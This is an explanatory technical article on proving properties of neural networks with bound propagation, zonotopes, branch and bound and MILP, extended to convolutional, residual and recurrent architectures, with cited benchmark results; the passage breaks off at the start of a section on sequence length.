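# Verifying Recurrent, Residual and Other Neural Networks Beyond the Feed-Forward Case

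## How feed-forward networks are verified, and what other architectures change

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods (the study of mathematical proofs about software and hardware) that deals with trained neural networks. A verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs have a given property for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do that, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. Engineers want proofs because neural networks have safety-critical uses, such as airborne collision avoidance, and because a tiny change to an input that a network handles correctly can produce a badly wrong output.

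Most of the methods assume a feed-forward network, which is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a vector $x$ from the layer before it and computes $f(Wx+b)$, where the matrix $W$ holds the weights, the vector $b$ holds the biases, and $f$ is an activation function that acts on each number separately. The map from $x$ to $Wx+b$ is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Affine maps are easy to reason about, so the difficulty comes from $f$. Verification work usually takes $f$ to be the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)=\max(0,v)$, which has only two straight pieces. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz observed in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) that almost all verification research had dealt with feed-forward networks.

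### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ on its outputs. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) formulates the problem as deciding whether an input $x$ exists for which $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$ both hold. The condition $Q$ describes the bad outputs, so it is the negation of what the user wants. If no such input exists, the solver returns UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"), which means that no allowed input leads to a bad output. If one exists, the solver returns SAT with a counterexample, a concrete input that anyone can check by running the network.

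Elboher and colleagues treat only conditions of the form $y > c$ on a single output $y$, but some other conditions can be reduced to this form. For example, to check whether $y_2 > y_1$ or $y_2 > y_3$ can hold, they add two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2-y_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2-y_3)$, sum the results, and check whether the sum can exceed zero.

The most common property to verify is local robustness. Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an image $x_0$ to class $c$, and choose a small radius $\epsilon$. The input condition allows every image whose pixels each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$, and the bad output condition is that some other class scores at least as high as $c$. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of that one image. Global robustness extends the requirement to all pairs of nearby inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness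 of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is much harder because a proof has to relate two runs of the network, while local robustness needs only one. The earlier method used for comparison in the paper handled 15 ReLU neurons, and the new method handles six layers of 50.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it can settle every query given enough time. Soundness takes priority, and the scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Tools give up completeness for speed. A sound but incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", which is unhelpful but not misleading.

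### Bounding the values of neurons

A query can sometimes be answered with little computation by passing sets of inputs through the network instead of single inputs. Value abstraction encloses the values that a layer can take in a simple shape and pushes the shape through the next layer, enlarging it wherever the exact result would be too complicated to store. If the shape that reaches the output does not overlap the bad region, no real output lies in that region. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come only from the enlargement.

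Intervals are the simplest shape. Athavale and colleagues use a small network that shows well where intervals go wrong. It has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, and one output:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=z_1+z_2.$$

Let the bad condition be $y \ge 2.75$. Interval arithmetic puts $x_1+x_2$ in $[0,2]$ and $x_1-x_2$ in $[-1,1]$. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and clips the second to $[0,1]$, so the sum lies in $[0,3]$. That range overlaps the bad region, so the attempt fails even though the property is true. In fact, $y$ equals the larger of $x_1+x_2$ and $2x_1$, which is never more than 2. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it treats the two hidden neurons as independent. The first reaches 2 only at the input $(1,1)$ and the second reaches 1 only at $(1,0)$, so no input achieves both.

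Zonotopes preserve some of that dependence. A zonotope expresses every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \ldots$, each of which ranges over $[-1,1]$. The vectors of multiples are called generators. In the example, $x_1=0.5+0.5\epsilon_1$ and $x_2=0.5+0.5\epsilon_2$. Affine maps act on such expressions exactly, so the inputs to the two hidden neurons become $1+0.5\epsilon_1+0.5\epsilon_2$ and $0.5\epsilon_1-0.5\epsilon_2$. Each quantity's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a smaller example, a network that adds $x$ to $-x$ and so always outputs 0. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, intervals give $[-1,1]$, while the two zonotope expressions cancel and leave exactly 0.

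The ReLU needs more care. Write $v$ for a neuron's input, $z$ for its output, and $[l,u]$ for the range of $v$. If the range lies on one side of zero, the neuron is stable: it outputs either 0 or $v$ itself, and the zonotope stays exact. If $l<0<u$, the neuron is unstable, and no single affine expression follows the bend at zero. The standard remedy, which *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) also describes for the tool PyRAT, encloses the bent graph in a parallelogram:

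$$z = \lambda v + \eta + \eta\,\epsilon_{\text{new}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad \eta=\frac{u(1-\lambda)}{2}.$$

The fresh noise variable $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ stands for the error of the approximation, so every unstable neuron adds one generator.

In the example the first hidden neuron is stable. The second has $l=-1$ and $u=1$, which gives $\lambda=0.5$ and $\eta=0.25$, so that $z_2$ becomes $0.25+0.25\epsilon_1-0.25\epsilon_2+0.25\epsilon_3$. Adding $z_1$ gives

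$$y=1.25+0.75\epsilon_1+0.25\epsilon_2+0.25\epsilon_3,$$

which lies in $[0,2.5]$. The bad region starts at 2.75, so the property holds. (Athavale and colleagues print this calculation with 0.5 as both the offset and the new coefficient. That larger parallelogram is still sound, but it brings the upper bound back to 3.)

A parallelogram has parallel sides, and for an unstable neuron this wastes space at the bottom. With $v=-1$, the zonotope above allows $z_2$ to be as low as $-0.5$, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Linear relaxation drops the requirement that the sides be parallel. The tightest convex region around the graph of the ReLU on $[l,u]$ is a triangle:

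$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge v,\qquad z\le\frac{u(v-l)}{u-l}.$$

The triangle's upper edge is the same line as the top of the parallelogram, as *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out, so the triangle is tighter only on the lower side. But keeping the full triangle for every neuron means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for each bound. Faster tools keep only one upper and one lower line per neuron. The lower line can be $z\ge\alpha v$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 competition, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent.

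How the verifier uses these lines matters as much as how tight they are. In the example, $z_1=x_1+x_2$ exactly, and the upper line for the second neuron is $z_2\le 0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.5$. Suppose the verifier stops at the hidden layer and inserts the largest values of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ separately. It gets $2+0.5+0.5=3$, no better than plain intervals. Back-substitution goes on until only the network's inputs remain:

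$$y\le(x_1+x_2)+0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.5=1.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.5.$$

The verifier only then inserts the largest inputs, $x_1=x_2=1$, and gets 2.5. The whole improvement over intervals comes from the two $x_2$ terms partly cancelling before this step. In a deeper network, the verifier applies the same procedure backwards through the layers, one at a time. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient in the current expression is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.

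The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier must bound the early layers before it can relax the later ones, and loose early bounds make everything after them looser. The triangle has area $|l|u/2$, so doubling both $l$ and $u$ quadruples the area of impossible values that the relaxation allows.

### Splitting cases and solving exactly

Suppose now that the bad condition is $y\ge 2.25$. No input reaches it, but an upper bound of 2.5 no longer proves that. Branch and bound handles this by splitting the query into cases, bounding each case, and splitting again where the bounds are still too loose. One can split on the unstable neuron. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $z_2=x_1-x_2$ and $y=2x_1\le 2$. If $x_1\le x_2$, then $z_2=0$ and $y=x_1+x_2\le 2$. Both cases are linear, and together they complete the proof. One can also split the input range, but this works more slowly here. Cutting the range of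 $x_1$ at 0.5 lowers the bound to about 2.33, and a second cut at 0.75 lowers it to 2.2. According to its developers' account in the competition report, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Splitting on neurons is complete for ReLU networks because each neuron needs at most one split, and a linear program remains after the last split.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) hands the whole query to a general-purpose optimiser that accepts linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1, along with four inequalities:

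$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge v,\qquad z\le u\,\delta,\qquad z\le v-l(1-\delta).$$

The inequalities force $z=v$ when $\delta=1$ and $z=0$ when $\delta=0$. To prune its search, the optimiser temporarily allows fractional values of $\delta$, and the inequalities then describe the triangle from the linear relaxation. Tight values of $l$ and $u$ therefore speed up the exact method as well. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding on smaller networks, after computing the ranges by bound propagation.

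Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treat verification as a problem about logical formulas. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes each ReLU as a formula with two alternatives: either $v\le0$ and $z=0$, or $v>0$ and $z=v$. The solver searches through combinations of alternatives as a propositional solver would, and a linear-programming routine checks whether any real numbers satisfy the current combination. If none do, the solver stores the conflict and avoids every later combination that contains it. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, follows this scheme but replaces the arithmetic check with bounding of the kind described above, so the boundary between exact and approximate tools is not very sharp.

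All the complete methods can run into exponential cost, and there is a reason for it: for ReLU networks with linear conditions, deciding a verification query is NP-complete. The problem belongs to the class NP because a list saying which neurons are active reduces it to a linear program. For hardness, Bollig presents a short reduction from 3SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether true/false values exist that satisfy a list of clauses with three literals each. Every logical variable becomes an input. For a clause such as "$X_1$ or $X_2$ or $X_3$" the network computes

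$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3),$$

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1 and the others are 0 or 1. A negated variable enters as $1-x$. The network adds up the clause values, and the query asks whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. One gap remains, since inputs are real numbers and could cheat by taking the value 0.3. An extra output for each input, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)-0.5$, closes it, because this expression is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and the query can demand that it be zero. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would thus be a fast solver for 3SAT, and few computer scientists expect one to exist.

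The hardness comes entirely from the nonlinear activation functions. Bollig notes that if the identity is the only activation function, a query with linear conditions becomes a linear program and takes polynomial time. Smooth activations can make verification harder still. If a specification language allows networks with the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and a logarithmic variant of the ReLU, deciding its statements is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, and nobody knows whether any algorithm solves that problem. Recurrent networks commonly use the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

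### Two techniques called abstraction

Structural abstraction simplifies the network itself, whereas the methods described so far simplify only the values inside it. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons in $N$ to build a smaller network $\bar N$ such that $N(x)\le\bar N(x)$ for every input $x$. Proving that $\bar N$ never exceeds the threshold $c$ therefore proves the same for $N$. A counterexample for $\bar N$ may be spurious, meaning that $N$ handles that input correctly. If so, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) relies on the same one-way implication from the merged network to the original.

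"Abstraction" therefore refers to two different techniques, and results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other. Some variants fit neither description neatly. For example, *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) puts abstract values such as intervals into the weight matrices, whereas the usual practice is to abstract what the neurons compute. The distinction matters for other architectures because the two techniques have different requirements. Value abstraction extends to a new kind of network once there is a sound enclosure for each new operation, even a crude one. Structural abstraction in the style of Elboher and colleagues needs an argument about the whole network, because merging neurons is safe only if one can tell in which direction a change in a neuron moves the output. Their argument for that uses the signs of the weights and the fact that the ReLU never decreases. Whether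 value abstraction works on a recurrent network, for example, is therefore only weak evidence about whether structural abstraction would.

### What other architectures change

A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across its input, so it is an affine map whose matrix is mostly zeros and repeats the same few entries. A skip connection adds the input $x$ of a block of layers to the layers' output $F(x)$, so the block computes $x+F(x)$. A network made of such blocks is called a residual network.

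Recurrent networks process sequences $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and store a vector between steps, the hidden state $h_t$. The simplest kind, the vanilla or Elman network, updates it by

$$h_t=f(W_x x_t+W_h h_{t-1}+b),$$

starting from a fixed $h_0$, and computes the output at step $t$ from $h_t$ by an ordinary layer. The matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the bias $b$ are the same at every step. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate the rule with a network that has a single hidden neuron, ReLU activation, both weights equal to 1 and no bias, so $h_t=\max(0,h_{t-1}+x_t)$ with $h_0=0$. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3 the state runs through 0.5, 2, 1, 0. Feed it the same four numbers in reverse and the state ends at 2, so a property of such a network has to speak of whole sequences. Their verification query accordingly has a fourth part, a bound $T_{\max}$ on the number of steps. The input condition restricts the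 inputs at every step up to $T_{\max}$, and the bad condition can ask for a violation at any of them.

Three things in this picture depart from the feed-forward case, and they cause different kinds of trouble.

With a skip connection, the connection graph is no longer a chain, and one value reaches the same neuron along two paths. The textbook network that adds $x$ to $-x$ is an example, since it computes $x + F(x)$ with $F(x)=-x$. Intervals lose the relation between the two paths in this network, while the zonotope keeps it. A bounding method that assumes each layer takes input only from the layer before it must be changed to track the extra connections, but the inequalities for individual neurons stay valid.

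Other architectures can use operations besides affine maps and activations of one variable. Gated recurrent cells such as the LSTM, as well as attention layers, multiply one computed quantity by another. Because a product depends on two inputs, *RNN-Guard* (2023), a method for certifying recurrent networks, encloses it between two planes instead of two lines. Branch and bound is also no longer guaranteed to be complete, because an unstable ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but a product or a sigmoid stays curved however many times its range is split.

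A recurrent network applies the same weights to a stored state at every step. For a fixed number of steps, one copy of the network per step gives an equivalent feed-forward network, so in principle every method above applies. In practice, long sequences are difficult because a zonotope gains a generator for each unstable neuron at each step, and any looseness in the enclosure of $h_{t-1}$ carries into the calculation of $h_t$. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) makes the related point that the usual shapes were designed for networks with a small, constant number of layers. The sequences that Jacoby and colleagues consider can run to hundreds of steps. If the property must hold for sequences of any length, no finite number of copies is enough, and the general problem is undecidable.

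## Convolutional and residual networks

Most image classifiers consist largely of convolutional layers, and deeper classifiers usually also have skip connections. The linear relaxations of the ReLU apply to both without modification. The main difficulty is memory for convolutional layers and precision for skip connections.

### Convolution as a sparse affine map

A convolutional layer arranges its neurons in a grid, with one neuron per channel at every position. Each neuron reads a small window of the previous layer, for instance 3×3 positions across all channels, and all neurons in a channel share the same weights. A verifier for fully connected networks can handle such a layer by writing out its full weight matrix. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, observed that verifiers of the time often did this and were less efficient as a result.

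If two neighbouring layers each have 32×32 positions and 32 channels, or 32,768 neurons, the full matrix between them has over a billion entries and takes about 4.3 GB in single precision. For a 3×3 convolution, at most 288 entries per neuron are nonzero, and storing only those takes about 38 MB.

To bound all the neurons of a layer by back-substitution, the verifier keeps one row of coefficients per neuron and multiplies the rows by the matrix of each earlier layer in turn. Boopathy and colleagues showed that the result keeps the form of a convolution, so a neuron's bound in terms of an earlier layer involves only a window of that layer. The savings come entirely from these windows and not from weight sharing, because each ReLU has its own range and therefore its own pair of lines, which makes the coefficients differ from one position to the next.

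The windows grow as they are traced back through the layers, though. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) give the rule in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*: a window of width $W$ becomes one of width $(W-1)s+f$ in the layer before, where $f$ is the filter's width and $s$ is its stride (the number of positions it moves at a time). With 3×3 filters and stride 1, the widths are 3, 5, 7 and so on. Fifteen layers back, the window is 31 positions wide, nearly the full width of a 32-pixel-wide image.

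Sparsity therefore helps less in deep networks, which is consistent with the running-time estimates by Boopathy and colleagues. For $m$ layers with $n$ filters of size $k\times k$ each and an $r\times r$ input, their method takes time $O(r^2m^6k^4n^3)$, while verifying the equivalent fully connected network takes $O(r^6m^2n^3)$. The ratio of the second to the first is $(r/(mk))^4$, so the advantage is gone once $mk$ is about as large as $r$. On convolutional networks without pooling, their method ran 3.4 to 10.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin, a bound propagation method for fully connected networks. When they rewrote Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, their method was only 1.4 to 5.2 times as fast.

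Müller and colleagues moved the computation to a graphics processor in a tool called GPUPoly. Graphics processors are good at multiplying dense matrices, so GPUPoly packs the coefficients of each window into a small dense block. To save work, it first finds the stable neurons with a quick interval pass, then back-substitutes only for the unstable ones. If the remaining matrix is still too large for memory, the tool processes it in chunks. To make the proofs valid for floating-point arithmetic, GPUPoly stores an interval for every coefficient, which doubles the memory use. Versions built on standard deep learning libraries ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons.

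Memory was still the bottleneck in 2026. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that α,β-CROWN must fit both the weights and the coefficient matrices on one accelerator, and explores splitting them across several accelerators, as developers do when they train large models.

All of this is value abstraction. Merging neurons carries over less directly to convolutional and residual networks. For example, *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) defines it for fully connected networks.

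### Batch normalisation and pooling

Batch normalisation rescales the values in a network. During training the scale depends on the current batch of examples, but a finished network uses fixed averages $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The layer then computes

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\epsilon$ is here a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is affine, so it costs no precision. The same goes for average pooling, which replaces a window by its mean.

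Max pooling keeps the largest value in a window and does need a relaxation. For two values, $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. If $a$ and $b$ both lie in $[0,1]$, their difference lies in $[-1,1]$, and the upper line of the ReLU gives

$$\max(a,b)\le 0.5a+0.5b+0.5.$$

Boopathy and colleagues derive a closed formula for windows of any size, and it gives the same line here. At $a=b=0$, this line allows a value of 0.5, although the maximum is 0.

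Their experiments suggest that this looseness matters. They report the certified radius, which is the largest $\epsilon$ for which the method proves that the class cannot change. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the average certified radius on MNIST handwritten digits was 0.0120 with max pooling and 0.0273 without. Attacks needed a larger perturbation to fool the network with pooling (0.1705 against 0.1240), so its smaller certified radius is more naturally explained by weaker proofs than by a less robust network. However, the averages cover only ten images, and the network with pooling also had the lower score on CLEVER, which estimates robustness without proving it.

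### Why a skip connection needs linear bounds

The smallest useful example of a residual network has one input and one ReLU:

$$y=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

The skip connection carries $x$, the other path computes $F(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output is $y=x+F(x)$. If $x$ is positive, the two paths cancel and $y=0$. If $x$ is negative, $y=x$. The true range of $y$ is therefore $[-1,0]$. Computing $x+F(x)$ is also one step of a simple numerical solver for a differential equation, which is the idea behind neural ODEs.

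If $x$ is in $[-1,1]$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is in $[0,1]$, and interval arithmetic bounds $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ by $[-2,1]$. The value $-2$ is unreachable because $x$ would have to be $-1$ on one path and $1$ on the other.

Linear bounds avoid this by leaving $x$ as a variable. On $[-1,1]$ the ReLU lies between $\alpha x$ and $0.5x+0.5$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The ReLU enters $y$ with a minus sign, so its upper line gives the lower bound on $y$, and its lower line gives the upper bound:

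$$y\ge x-(0.5x+0.5)=0.5x-0.5\ge-1,$$

$$y\le x-\alpha x=(1-\alpha)x\le 1-\alpha.$$

The result is exact, $[-1,0]$, with $\alpha=1$ and loosens to $[-1,1]$ with $\alpha=0$. A zonotope gives $[-1,0.5]$, because the lower edge of its parallelogram has slope 0.5.

So the upper bound depends entirely on the slope $\alpha$, a choice that seems harmless for the ReLU on its own. Some tools pick the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines, but in this example every slope leaves the same area. Tuning $\alpha$ by gradient methods, as α,β-CROWN does, works better because the bound $1-\alpha$ improves steadily until $\alpha$ reaches 1.

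Intervals lose no precision when the two paths move in the same direction. For $y=x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ they give $[-1,2]$, which is exact. A real block has many weights of both signs, so we should expect some cancellation, and the lost precision accumulates from block to block. If we pass the output of $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ through a second and third copy of the block, intervals give $[-3,1]$ and then $[-4,1]$. The true range stays at $[-1,0]$, because the later blocks receive no positive inputs and change nothing. Linear bounds with $\alpha=1$ also give this range, because the upper bound of 0 after the first block makes the next ReLU inactive.

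The verifier must therefore preserve the correlation between the two paths by tracing both back to where they split and combining their coefficients there before substituting any numeric bounds.

### Bound propagation on a general graph

For one common type of residual block, Boopathy and colleagues do this with a formula that adds the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, to the coefficients for $F$. Müller and colleagues back-substitute through the two branches separately and add the coefficients neuron by neuron where the branches meet. Each solution is specific to a particular layout.

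The general version comes from Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, who released it as the software library auto_LiRPA. They treat the network as a computational graph, in which every node is an input or an operation and an edge runs from each node to the nodes that use its value. The graph must not contain cycles. To bound an output, the algorithm goes through these steps:

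1. Give the output node the coefficient 1 and all other nodes the coefficient 0. (With several outputs, the coefficients are matrices, and the 1 becomes an identity matrix.)
2. Pick a node whose users have all had their turn, and replace its value by a linear bound in terms of its own inputs. For a ReLU, the sign of the coefficient decides between the upper and the lower line.
3. Add the resulting coefficients to whatever the input nodes have already collected, add any constant to a running total, and reset the coefficient of the node itself to 0.
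4. Continue until only the network's inputs have nonzero coefficients, and then insert the most extreme allowed inputs.

To find an upper bound in the example, we write $r$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and start with a coefficient of 1 on the output $y$. Processing $y$ adds 1 to the coefficient of $x$ and $-1$ to that of $r$. Processing $r$ then adds $-\alpha$ to the coefficient of $x$, giving $1-\alpha$, as before.

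Step 2 in effect visits the nodes in reverse topological order, so that each node comes after every node that depends on it. The order affects precision as well as speed. Suppose the value of a ReLU travels along two paths and arrives at the output with coefficients $+1$ and $-1$. An algorithm that processed each arrival separately would use the upper line for one and the lower line for the other. The resulting bound would be sound but looser than necessary, because the gap between the lines would remain as error. If the algorithm waits for both arrivals, the coefficients sum to 0 and the ReLU contributes nothing to the bound. Xu and colleagues implement this with a counter at each node that tracks how many dependent nodes are still unprocessed, and they prove that the final bounds are sound.

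The procedure resembles backpropagation, which computes gradients by a backward pass through the same graph. As with gradients, nobody has to derive the bounds for a new architecture by hand, as long as each of its operations has a rule for its own linear bounds. α,β-CROWN, which builds on auto_LiRPA, came first again in the 2026 competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

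Computing the ranges $[l,u]$ on which the ReLU lines depend takes the most time. For the best precision, the algorithm has to run again for each layer of hidden neurons, treating that layer as the output. Xu and colleagues also offer faster combinations. One of them computes the hidden ranges with intervals and does a single backward pass from the real output. Its drawback, as the example above shows, is that the interval pass ignores the fact that the two paths inside every block share an input.

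### Results on ordinary networks

How much these methods can prove about a network depends heavily on how it was trained. Networks trained without taking a verifier's bounds into account are harder to verify.

Boopathy and colleagues tested small residual networks on MNIST. With two, three and four residual blocks, the average certified radii were 0.0197, 0.0202 and 0.0166, and certification took about 2, 10 and 28 seconds per image. Attacks succeeded at radii of 0.0348, 0.0423 and 0.0676. The attack radius was 1.8 times the certified radius with two blocks and 4.1 times with four, though the test again used ten images. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, certifying a seven-layer convolutional network took about an hour and a half per image and gave a radius of 0.0003.

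GPUPoly made it feasible to verify much larger networks. On an ordinary convolutional network with 88,000 neurons, it proved robustness at radius 8/255 for 8,885 of the 9,901 MNIST test images that the network classified correctly, with a median time of 0.27 seconds. Müller and colleagues also tested residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two of these networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses perturbed images generated by an attack, in this case projected gradient descent (PGD). Such training tends to make a network more robust, but it does not make the verifier's bounds tight. At radius 1/500, GPUPoly verified 85% of the correctly classified images for a 12-layer network and 79% for an 18-layer one, with a median time of 397 seconds for the latter.

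An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, and the radius of 1/500 is only about half a step. The region therefore contains no image that such a file could store, except the original. The proofs are valid for real-valued inputs and show that the method can handle a network of this size, but they provide little evidence of robustness to visible changes.

CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden ranges, verified none of these images. It also failed on every image for the ordinarily trained networks without skip connections, so skip connections cannot be the only reason for its failure.

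More recent work reduces the time spent computing the ranges of hidden neurons. In branch and bound, every split narrows the set of possible inputs, and ideally the verifier would recompute all the ranges each time. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where this takes 10 seconds per subproblem. Its alternative, which takes 0.3 seconds, uses the linear constraint from the split to shrink the box of inputs and then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds over the smaller box. In some instances the full method cut the number of subproblems by 96%.

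Other work limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The allowed inputs form a ball, and the values in the next layer form an ellipsoid. α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that tunes the slopes, draws its ReLU lines over a box around those values. The corners of a box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so for 10,000 neurons they are 100 times as far. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted shape that the affine map produces and use the sparsity of convolutions to limit the computation. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the share of images classified correctly with a proof of robustness rose by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over earlier methods. Tight proofs of this type had previously required networks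 whose training limited how fast the output can change. The paper formulates the method for a plain chain of layers, so the gains do not automatically extend to residual networks.

### Results on networks trained to be verifiable

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the training objective, so the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extended DiffAI, one such method, to deep residual networks with "abstract layers", which adjust the precision of the analysis without changing the network's output.

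Müller and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much difference training makes. Of the first 1,000 test images, they tried to verify those that the network classified correctly.

| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Classified correctly | Verified by GPUPoly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
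| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

ResNet18 was trained both ways. With DiffAI, the median time drops by a factor of more than 20,000, even though the radius is almost 16 times as large. Most neurons in the DiffAI network are stable, so back-substitution usually stops early. For a minority of images it does not, and those take orders of magnitude longer. DiffAI training also lowers accuracy from 82% to 37%. The paper's abstract highlights a 34.5-millisecond proof for a network with a million neurons, but that network classifies only 36% of the images correctly.

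Early stopping and parallel hardware also make GPUPoly much faster than DeepPoly, an earlier tool that computes the same bounds. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took around 41 hours on a CPU for a single image at radius 8/255, on an 18-layer residual network trained with DiffAI.

Xu and colleagues used auto_LiRPA for certified training. Because their algorithm works on any computational graph, they could make the training loss the output node, so the backward pass bounds one number instead of one per class. For WideResNet, a residual network with wide layers, an epoch of this training on CIFAR-10 took 75 seconds, compared with 19 for normal training. With a separate bound for each class, training ran out of memory.

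More elaborate architectures did not clearly improve verified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a plain seven-layer convolutional network reached a verified accuracy of 33.4%. DenseNet (32.4%), WideResNet (32.2%) and ResNeXt (31.8%), which all have skip connections, did slightly worse. On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, WideResNet did better than the plain network, reaching 15.9% compared with 12.7%. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64×64 pixels, WideResNet reached 8.7%.

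Research on certified training has mostly used plain networks without skip connections. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network of this kind and describes it as widely adopted. Recent figures for residual networks are therefore scarce, but *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) reports some for compressed ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At radius 8/255, with a pruning level of 0.5, the network had an accuracy of 48.7% and a certified accuracy of 31.2%. At radius 2/255, with weights stored in 16 bits, the figures were 65.8% and 48.7%. The certificates came from α-CROWN without branch and bound, because complete methods do not scale well to networks of this size. The 31.2% is close to what Xu and colleagues got from WideResNet five years earlier, although pruning probably lowered the newer result.

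At the larger radius, Lipschitz-constrained networks have overtaken certified training with bound propagation. They are built so that the output can change by at most a fixed multiple, called a Lipschitz constant, of the change in the input. If the constant is small and the winning class leads by a wide enough margin, a single ordinary run of the network proves robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Juston (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, constructs residual networks with this guarantee, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scale a design without convolutions to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. These methods fix the guarantee before training, so they cannot certify a ResNet already trained in the usual way.

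## Unrolling recurrent networks and the growth of error over time

Unrolling turns a recurrent network into a feed-forward one by making a copy of it for every time step. The copy for step $t$ reads the input $x_t$ and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ from the previous copy, and passes $h_t$ to the next. For the one-neuron network of Jacoby and colleagues, two steps give

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+x_2).$$

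For sequences of a fixed length $T$, the recurrent network and its unrolled version are equivalent, so a proof or counterexample for one also holds for the other. All copies share the same weights, but as with convolutional layers, the verifier still needs separate lines for each copy of a neuron.

### What a longer sequence costs

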